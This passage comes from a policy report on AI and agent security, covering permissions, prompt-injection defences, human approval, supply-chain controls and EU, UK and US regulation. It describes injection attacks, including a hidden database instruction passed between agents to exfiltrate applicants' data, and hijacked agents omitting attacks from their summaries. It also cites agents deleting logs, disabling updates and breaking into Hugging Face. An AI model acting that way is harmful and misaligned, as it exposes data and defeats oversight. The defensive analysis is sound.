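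Another objection is that requirements turn into a checklist. Gekker and colleagues accept that written standards alone do not prevent failures, and point out that the US nuclear regulator moved from checking compliance to basing inspections on risk after the Three Mile Island accident. Newman would rate companies on outcomes, because following a recommended practice does not always make a system safer.

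A system can also pass an outcome test without being secure. PIGuard's perfect score against a fixed set of attacks, for example, was misleading. A requirement should therefore specify the test as well as the pass mark, and the test should include an attacker who adapts to the defence. The number of past breaches is a poor substitute for such a test, because breaches are rare and organisations do not always report them.

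Critics also say that security protects against attackers but not against the system's own errors. The agencies cover some of these errors under "behaviour risks". In one of their examples, an agent meant to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent without permission to change update settings could not do this.

Evidence from incidents without an attacker supports the same measures. The UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which agents had open access to the internet. According to a summary by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the report identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage.

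But permissions cannot prevent a wrong decision that the agent is allowed to make. The assistant could book an urgent patient into a routine slot even when every control works as designed. A security-first policy therefore needs a separate accuracy requirement, such as a maximum error rate on a sample of real referrals that clinicians have already sorted.

### Measured benefits and expert judgement

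Researchers have measured the benefits of some of the main requirements in experiments or in working software. The case for others rests on incidents and expert opinion, including the importance ranking that Gekker and colleagues compiled.

| Requirement | Main choice for the designer | Measured benefit | Place in the expert ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and separate identities | Whose access the agent uses, and for how long | Yes for limits on tools, in benchmarks; none found for identities | 3rd (permission frameworks) |
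| Separating untrusted text from actions | Filter the text, or restrict what it can influence | Yes, in benchmarks | Not listed separately |
| Human approval | Which actions need it | None found | Not listed separately |
| Safe formats, signatures and component lists | What to sign, and what to list | None found | Not listed separately |
| Memory-safe languages | New code only, or old code too | Yes, in Android | 5th (a related measure, AI that writes secure code) |
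| Confidential computing | Which stages to protect | None found | 4th |
| Protection of weights | Which attackers to plan for | None found | 8th (a tamper-proof module) |

The ranking comes from 14 workshop participants, who scored research and policy areas for importance. It does not measure how many attacks each area would stop. Its authors disclose commercial interests, and these extend to the recommendation on agent permissions.

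None of the four ranked measures in the table made the workshop's list of the ten most cost-effective areas. On that list, cost includes complexity and coordination, and the score also reflects how far others are already addressing the problem. The list is meant for people choosing where the field should invest, so it does not show that restricting an agent's permissions is poor value for a hospital.

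### Permissions and identities for agents

In the agencies' "confused deputy" scenario, the owner of a purchasing agent gives it access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when installing the agent. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can therefore alter contracts and approve payments.

A designer first has to choose whose identity the agent uses. An agent that uses an employee's account is easy to set up, but it can do everything the employee can. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys. Staff can then tell the agent's actions from a person's and cancel its access without locking anyone out.

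The agencies prefer credentials that expire when the job is complete and a permission check at every sensitive action, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. They also advise against letting agents change their own permissions or write to the logs.

An agent should have only the permissions its job requires. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs updates can write to any file on company computers. A staff member with no authority over the firewall logs asks it to apply a patch and tidy up those logs. The agent deletes them because nothing prevents it. An agent that could only install approved packages could not have deleted them.

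Network access deserves the same treatment. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, which is to block connections by default where possible and allow only those the task needs. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It tells organisations not to rely only on the model's built-in safeguards, and to be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. It also warns that an agent may find a flaw in the sandbox, so valuable keys should still be kept out of it.

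Ma and colleagues tested limits on tools using Progent, which restricts an agent to the tool calls that the user's request requires. Their adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent and 7.7% of the time with Progent. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most seven percentage points on the models tested. These were simulated tasks, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. There is no similar trial of separate identities or short-lived credentials. The case for them rests on incidents such as the attack on LiteLLM, where a key that nobody had cancelled helped attackers get a token with far more permissions than its task needed.

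### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do. A designer can also make hijacking harder by ensuring that text from strangers can't determine the agent's actions. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, does this by splitting the work between two models. In the hospital's assistant, it would work as follows.

1. A privileged model sees the staff member's request and a description of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program: read the letter, extract the clinic and the urgency, find a slot, book it, and email a confirmation.
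2. A quarantined model reads the letter and returns the clinic and the urgency. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each tool call. One rule might allow a confirmation to go only to the address in the patient's record.

A sentence planted in the letter can still make the quarantined model return the wrong clinic, but it cannot add a step that exports patient records, because the privileged model wrote the steps without seeing the letter.

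*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues later gave teams of agents 112 professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In separate injection tests, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. One of the researchers helped design CaMeL and works for an AI security company, so reporting a large drop in completion rate runs against that researcher's likely interest.

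The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. In one demonstration with individually protected agents, the team hid an instruction in a database. A coordinating agent asked the database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL kept the hidden instruction away from the planning models of the first two agents, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

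The team's remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It stopped every attack in the tests and lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. Buyers of multi-agent systems should therefore ask for tests of the whole system, since testing each agent separately would have missed this flaw.

These experiments ran CaMeL without rules about data. They show that attackers could not add steps, but not whether an attacker could change a value within a permitted step, such as the account number on an invoice. Ma and colleagues found that vague requests carry the most risk. With no defence and the standard attack, injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when users left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list", and at most 63.9% of the time when the request named the action. "Pay the bill in this file"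 is less vague than the to-do list request, but the file still supplies the amount and the payee. The hospital can remove much of this risk by taking the payee's account from its own supplier register.

ROPE is a defence that allows a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. In tests, it kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request and reduced task completion by at most seven points. Several of ROPE's designers also ran the tests, so a buyer should want an independent result.

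Filters are simpler to install than any of these designs, but they can reduce task completion more. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI lowered it by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a detector cut GPT-4o's task completion under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%.

### What a 99% filter lets through

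Suppose a filter stops 99% of injected messages and an attacker sends 1,000. On average, 10 get through. If the messages are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. With 69 messages, that chance is about 50%.

| Share of messages stopped | Average number through, out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 99.996% |
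| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

Like repeated attempts on a model, real messages are not independent, so the calculation can be too pessimistic. But an attacker who learns from each attempt does better than the calculation suggests, as PIGuard's rise from 0% to 28.0% shows. The table gives policy authors a reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it is not a forecast.

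Two agents could handle the hospital's invoices behind the 99% filter. One can pay any invoice up to $5,000, and the other can only draft payments for a clerk to review. In the worst case, each agent obeys every injected message it receives, and every false payment is for $5,000. The paying agent then makes ten false payments on average, a loss of $50,000. The drafting agent sends the clerk ten false drafts on average. If the clerk catches nine in ten, the average loss is $5,000, but the chance of at least one false payment is still about 63%.

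The hospital can improve on this by having its payment software reject any draft whose account number does not match the supplier register. The wording of a message cannot change the result of that comparison, so a thief would have to alter the register or control a registered account. The hospital could then let the agent pay small invoices that also match a purchase order and send the rest to the clerk.

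The filter is still useful in this arrangement, because without it the clerk would face 1,000 false drafts instead of ten and would probably miss more of them. The drafting agent must also lack other powerful tools, because an agent that cannot make payments but can email the supplier list to a stranger is still dangerous.

### Human approval and its limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Deleting important records, resetting a system and sending data out of the network all need a person's approval. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until someone reviews them.

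The main limit is the clerk's attention. If the hospital receives 1,000 genuine invoices a month and a clerk spends two minutes on each, approval takes about 33 hours. If ten false drafts are mixed in, the clerk sees about a hundred genuine ones for every false one and may start to approve by habit. The nine-in-ten catch rate above was an assumption, and there is no good published figure to replace it. The hospital can measure its own rate by planting a few false drafts each month.

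Approval also depends on what the clerk sees. A hijacked agent can leave the attack out of its summary, as hijacked agents generally did in Gray Swan's competition. The approval screen should therefore show the supplier, account and amount directly from the hospital's records and the original invoice, and mark any difference between them.

Agents can also act too fast for people to monitor. According to ICAEW, however, the AI Security Institute's report describes human vigilance as more crucial than technical barriers for more capable agents. These views are compatible if people approve a few irreversible actions in advance and automatic limits apply to all other actions.

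For actions of moderate importance, the agencies suggest that several agents agree before one proceeds. This saves staff time, but a second agent is a weaker check than a clerk who works from separate records. The same text may mislead several copies of a model, and the job-applicant demonstration shows that a planted instruction can pass from one agent to the next.

### File formats, signatures and component lists

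The requirement for file formats, to accept only those that hold plain numbers, leaves little to decide. Signatures and component lists involve more choices.

To sign a file, a publisher computes a fingerprint from its contents and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The hospital recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the key's holder signed it, but not that the file is harmless. A model trained on poisoned data can have a valid signature, and the malicious LiteLLM packages of October 2026 had valid signatures too.

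A publisher can also sign a record of how it built the file, including the address of the source code. A customer who compared that address with the official one could have noticed that the LiteLLM packages came from a lookalike copy. This check works only if the attackers cannot forge the record, so a separate system that the publisher's engineers do not control would have to produce it. The agencies refer developers to SLSA, a framework for protecting software through each stage of its production.

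After the October attack, a hospital with a current component list for every machine could search for the poisoned version instead of asking each department. The agencies point buyers to CISA's minimum contents for such lists and to a G7 paper on lists for AI systems. For the hospital's assistant, the list should also cover the model's version, the add-ons and the tool servers. The supplier should provide a software-searchable update with every release, because an out-of-date document in a procurement folder is the kind of checklist the critics object to.

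Agents need a further control because they choose tools by reading the tools' descriptions. The agencies warn that attackers publish tools with names similar to legitimate ones, and that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. They recommend a register of approved tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard, neutral format.

Nobody appears to have measured how many attacks signatures or component lists prevent. The case for requiring them is that they cost suppliers little and let customers answer questions they all ask after an incident.

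### Memory-safe languages

Programmers write much low-level software, including operating systems and drivers, in C and C++. These languages let a program write past the end of its reserved memory, and an attacker who controls what it writes may be able to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for most of these mistakes, many before the program runs.

Android provides some of the best evidence. Google's developers kept most of the old code and wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The industry norm is about 70%. The drop in the count shows that the improvement is real, since a share can also fall when other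 kinds of flaw increase.

Vander Stoep, who works for Google, also compares flaws per line of code. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code, which has about five million lines. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Vander Stoep calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold. An estimate based on one flaw is uncertain, and the Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. But even if it had six flaws, or 1.2 per million lines, the rate in C and C++ would still be more than 800 times higher.

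Google found the one flaw before release, and Android's memory manager would have made it impossible to exploit, because unused "guard" areas turned the faulty write into a crash. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks that programmers mark "unsafe" because it does things the language cannot fully check. A requirement to use Rust should therefore keep the older protections in place.

The figures also partly weaken the objection that security slows work. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The two groups of developers overlapped considerably, which makes the comparison fairer, but Google did not assign the work at random, and easier projects may have gone to Rust. Other companies may not see the same gains while their programmers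 are still learning Rust.

The designer then has to decide what to do with old code. Google's flaw of November 2026 was a memory error in a C++ file that may be almost a decade old, so writing new code elsewhere in Rust did not prevent it. Rewriting everything would be slow, so it makes sense to start with programs that read files from strangers. Google has already replaced the Chromium browser's software for reading certain images and fonts, and a hospital's supplier could begin with the program that opens scanned letters. AI may speed up the work. Gekker and colleagues suggest using it to translate old C and C++ code, but warn that AI systems often write insecure code, so the translations need testing.

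Most of the intrusions into AI software described earlier came through missing logins, exposed keys or poisoned packages. Memory safety would not have prevented these, because they are possible in any programming language. The memory-safety requirement matters most for graphics drivers, the firmware built into hardware, and software that separates customers on shared machines.

### Confidential computing and the protection of weights

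A computer has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing decrypts and processes the data in a protected area of the processor that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed statement of which code is running there, which is called attestation. A hospital could check this statement before sending a letter to a rented model.

Running a model in a protected area could have helped against the intruders who copied customers' prompts as these arrived at hosting companies, if the prompts had stayed encrypted until they reached that area. It would not stop prompt injection, because the model would still process the planted instructions.

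Designers have to choose which stages to protect. According to Gekker and colleagues, current projects concentrate on running finished models, although further training handles equally sensitive material. Owners also need new ways to monitor a system whose memory they cannot inspect, especially during an incident. Different chips have no common attestation format, and Gekker and colleagues call for rigorous measurements of the effect on speed. A policy can reasonably ask suppliers whether they offer confidential computing, but a general requirement would be premature.

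The security requirements for model weights depend on who is likely to want them. A developer of a leading model has to plan for intelligence services and can use RAND's security levels to specify which attackers its defences should withstand. A hospital that runs a public open-weight model needs only to check that nobody has altered its copy, unless it has trained the model further on its own letters.

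Confidential computing may also eventually let a company run its closed model on a hospital's own servers without revealing the weights to the hospital, so the letters would never leave the building. The hospital would have to maintain that hardware and install its security updates itself.

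## Deciding which security duties belong in law

A hospital can write most of these design requirements into its contracts if suppliers want its business. Whether a government should make some of them compulsory for all suppliers depends on why suppliers leave security work undone and whether a law would change this at a reasonable cost.

### Why suppliers underinvest in security

Anderson (2001), a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses. In cases of cash machine fraud, for example, American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their system was secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security and still suffered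 more fraud, which Anderson attributed to carelessness among banks that could pass on their losses.

The same problem can arise with the hospital's booking assistant. Suppose that extra security work would cost the supplier $100,000 and remove a flaw that has a 10% chance of causing a breach. A breach would cost the supplier $300,000 in repairs and lost customers, and would cost hospitals and patients $2 million. On average the work would save the supplier only $30,000, so a supplier that considers only its own losses will skip it, although it would save all the parties together $230,000. The law could change this decision without shifting the whole loss to the supplier. If the supplier had to pay half of the other parties' losses, its average saving would be 0.1 × ($300,000 + $1,000,000), or $130,000, which is more than the work costs.

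These numbers are invented, but real breaches often cost companies little. *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) found that a typical incident cost the affected company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. This figure excludes customers' losses and is a poor guide to rare disasters such as the Binance theft, though an opponent of regulation could cite it as evidence that most breaches are minor.

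Hospitals could pay more for a safer product if they could recognise one. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) explains the difficulty with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average value, $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. A hospital comparing two AI products has a similar problem, because a filter that stops every attack in the supplier's test may fail against an attacker who adapts.

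Better information for buyers would still not protect people harmed by products they did not buy. Anderson (2001) repeats the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop those computers from attacking someone else's. AI adds a new version of this problem. Agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer in that test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

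### Objections to legal duties

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. If the paperwork for a product costs €100,000, that is 5% of annual revenue for a company that sells €2 million a year and 0.001% for one that sells €10 billion. Volunteers who write open-source software may have no revenue. A law that made them responsible for every flaw might lead them to stop publishing, and many AI systems depend on their work.

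Large companies may gain from security rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites around the time the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors and tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both effects had faded overall by the end of the year, although they lasted in advertising. The law concerned privacy, so the study is only indirect evidence about security rules.

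Rules can also stay in force after the advice behind them changes. Many organisations once required staff to change passwords every few months. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) showed that an attacker who knew an old password could work out its replacement within seconds in about 41% of cases, because people made predictable changes. NIST has advised against routine changes since 2017. An organisation bound by a strict rule would have had to keep requiring them, and an auditor would have counted this as good security practice.

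Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the EU's AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo considers the EU's recent changes to the Act mostly cosmetic because they postpone the duties without reducing them.

### What earlier security laws achieved

The best-studied security laws require companies to tell people when their personal data leaks. US states adopted these laws at different times, which let researchers compare states before and after adoption. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, but notification is also one of the cheaper duties a law can impose.

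Forcing organisations to spend on security seems to work less well than persuading them. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested before suffering a breach had fewer security failures later, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure prompted the investment. Organisations that act only under pressure may be worse at security to begin with, so the study does not show that the pressure itself reduced the benefit. Still, it suggests that regulators should not expect compulsory measures to work as well as voluntary ones.

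Exemptions have had mixed results too. Many state notification laws excuse organisations that had encrypted the lost data. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found that publicised losses did not fall among hospitals that used encryption, and that losses through internal fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does not stop dishonest staff, and some employees may take less care of a laptop they believe is safe.

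No comparable study covers AI-specific rules, because most are too new or have not taken effect. The case for them rests on the economic argument and on evidence from older laws.

### The current rules compared

The main instruments differ most in whom they cover and what happens to those who ignore them.

| Instrument | Who has duties | Main security duties | Timing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
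| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that supply them | Resist data poisoning, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Model developers | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025 | Fines on the same scale, available since 2 August 2026 |
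| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Secure design, updates, reports of exploited flaws | Reports from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Fines up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare and cloud services | Manage risks, including those from suppliers; report incidents | Through national laws, due by October 2024 | Fines up to at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
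| UK AI security code and ETSI standard | Anyone who adopts them | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Code published in January 2025 | None |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, plus data centres, managed IT providers and critical suppliers | Manage risks; report incidents | Not yet law | Fines up to £17 million or 4% of turnover, as introduced |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers by choice | Early government access to some models | Framework due by 1 August 2026 | None against developers who decline |
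| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

Where a fine refers to turnover, the higher figure applies. The Cyber Resilience Act dates come from the text the EU adopted in 2024.

### The European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output. The threats it lists include data poisoning, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and the measures against them must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances". That wording should stay useful longer than a list of products, but a supplier cannot tell from it how much protection is enough. Harmonised standards are meant to specify that.

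According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons for the postponement, which became law on 27 July 2026, are the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), dated 3 December, reports that duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

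The postponement also changes which systems escape the duties. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties apply to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption, according to Legal 500. For other systems, the rule gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make the product safer. Private hospitals buying high-risk systems in 2027 should therefore ask for the security measures in the contract.

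An assistant that only books appointments is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that judges how urgently patients need treatment may qualify as a medical device, and the later date could then apply.

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, including against theft of the weights. It does not set a security level comparable to RAND's SL3 or SL4. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August.

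The Cyber Resilience Act covers products more generally. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send them a fuller notification within 72. The Act normally requires security updates for at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. It exempts software that volunteers develop outside any commercial activity, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds an open-source component into a product it sells is responsible for the product. This answers much of the objection about volunteers, because the duty falls on the company that earns money from their work.

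NIS2 puts duties on the organisations that use such products. A large hospital in the EU must manage its cyber risks, check the security of its suppliers and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Its directors must approve its risk-management measures. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many missed the deadline, so a hospital's actual duties depend on its country.

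Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant, says the need to align these laws has made the AI Act harder to implement (Report, *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act removes part of the overlap, since a high-risk AI system that meets its requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Each incident may still need several reports, which takes time from the people repairing the damage.

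### The United Kingdom

Britain began with voluntary advice. Its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for developers and organisations that use AI, from staff training to the safe disposal of models and data. The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard. The standard is voluntary, though buyers can require it in a contract and a later law could refer to it.

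The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the legal duties in Britain's rules for essential services to data centres, managed IT providers and suppliers that those services depend on. The Bill reached the House of Lords in 2026, where the government proposed 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Holmes, a member of the House, says the amendments would let ministers require some technology contracts to pass a security check before they are signed.

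One amendment, which the government tabled on 19 October, is meant to help investigators understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that ministers are also considering how organisations could report near misses. These matter for AI agents because an agent that briefly escapes its limits has shown that the limits failed, even if it does no damage.

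Other members want to go further. Lord Tarassenko has proposed statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which now tests models largely by agreement with developers. Lord Birt objects that the Bill covers only 12 sectors and wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government has so far resisted a single regulator. Sector regulators know their own fields, such as how clinics work, but a single body could hire enough AI specialists to examine a tool that appears in every sector.

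The Lords have also debated making executives personally liable (SC Media UK, *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*). NCC Group, a British security company, questions whether the Bill's requirements will "translate into measurable improvements" (ITPro, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*). The Bill's supporters could answer by publishing, from the first year, how many incidents each sector reports and how quickly its organisations recover.

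### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select these partners together.

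The order describes a voluntary framework for the 30-day access and states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or approval of new models, although National Law Review calls the access a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, agencies define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

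A 30-day review may be long enough to run the tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved AISI's hardest cyber range in under a day. Checking each run's records for cheating may take longer.

Although early access is described as voluntary, the government may still restrict the model of a developer that refuses it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

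Outsiders cannot judge the scheme well because the government has kept the framework private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked the president to publish it. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a published test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to the list of participating companies or the rules for choosing partners.

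The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor what their models can do and stop them from entering other systems, an internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent committee of the board oversees the work. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have joined. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

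On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance. Neither deadline has passed, and a company can meet the December one before its auditor has examined anything.

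The accord sets no common test and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose and pay its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this arrangement among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In one group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories then polluted less. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, and six companies are too few for a similar experiment. But if Congress turned the accord into law, as the accord allows, it could copy the central fund and the spot checks.

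### Naming AI a critical-infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology, and gives each a lead agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in August 2026 that AI become another sector, led by CISA. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises the group's argument that a few companies supply models to many other sectors, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once, and that designation would make federal money and tools available.

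Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself impose security requirements, but other laws can attach duties to the designation. For example, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write reporting rules for organisations in the designated sectors. Companies would therefore need to know whether they belong to the AI sector. The proposal includes organisations involved in deploying and operating AI systems, which could cover a hospital that uses a single AI booking assistant. Hospitals already belong to the healthcare sector, and most cloud companies fit under information technology. SC Media also warns of rivalry between agencies, since the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

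In a commentary for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, supports designation but does not want it to become a "regulatory hammer" that slows the use of AI. Rosiek wants organisations to plan for recovery and test themselves against outcomes. Recovery deserves more attention than most security rules give it, but restoring a backup does not retrieve stolen patient records or model weights.

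Singapore drew a narrower boundary by regulating only large data centres. A bill that its parliament passed on 7 October 2026 requires licences for data centres with average annual revenue of at least S$100 million from local users, or electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts. These thresholds exempt small operators, and a company can check for itself whether it meets either one. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres qualify. The regulator can fine an operator up to S$1 million or 10% of its local turnover, and changes to another law require most large centres to report cyber incidents. Some members of parliament worried that investors would go to neighbouring countries.

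For the US, a short list of model developers and data centres above a stated size would be easier to justify than a new sector covering everyone who uses AI. A failure at a listed developer or data centre could affect many customers at once, and there are few enough of them for CISA to know each one.

### A shield for firms that take basic steps

Robert Knake, a former US deputy national cyber director, wants a law that holds companies liable for harm from their software unless they have taken certain basic steps. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* that making companies responsible for every error "will kill off software development". Knake now works for a firm that invests in cybersecurity companies, which could gain from such a law. Software licences commonly disclaim most responsibility for damage, so the law,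 which people call a liability shield, would also create a liability.

In the booking-assistant example, the supplier would spend $100,000 on the work because its average liability would otherwise be higher. It could also predict the cost, which is difficult under a law that leaves courts to decide what was reasonable. Several states have tried a weaker version. Ohio, for example, passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework. There is no good measurement of whether companies there have fewer breaches.

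The list of basic steps would be hard to write. Knake's example is using the most current version of an open-source package that is known to be secure. But for nearly two hours on 21 October, during LiteLLM's second compromise of the year, its newest version on PyPI was malicious but had a genuine signature. A company that upgraded automatically might have claimed the shield while its passwords were being stolen. A better condition would set a deadline only for fixes to known flaws.

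Two other speakers at the same event raised practical doubts. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, said that AI changes the threat because outsiders can trick the code itself into misbehaving. A shield could therefore require limits on an agent's permissions, but could not sensibly require a model that never obeys planted text. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University stressed that organisations find it hard to list all the code they run. Without such a list, a company could not show which version it was using, so the shield would give it a reason to keep one.

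A law would also have to say who must prove that the steps were taken. Anderson's cash machine cases suggest that the company should, because it holds the records. If injured customers had to prove that the steps were not taken, suppliers could claim, as the British banks did, that their systems were secure. Congress should let a regulator update the list of steps every year or two, with notice, so that the shield does not protect outdated practice.

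### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing whether existing law is enough. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves".

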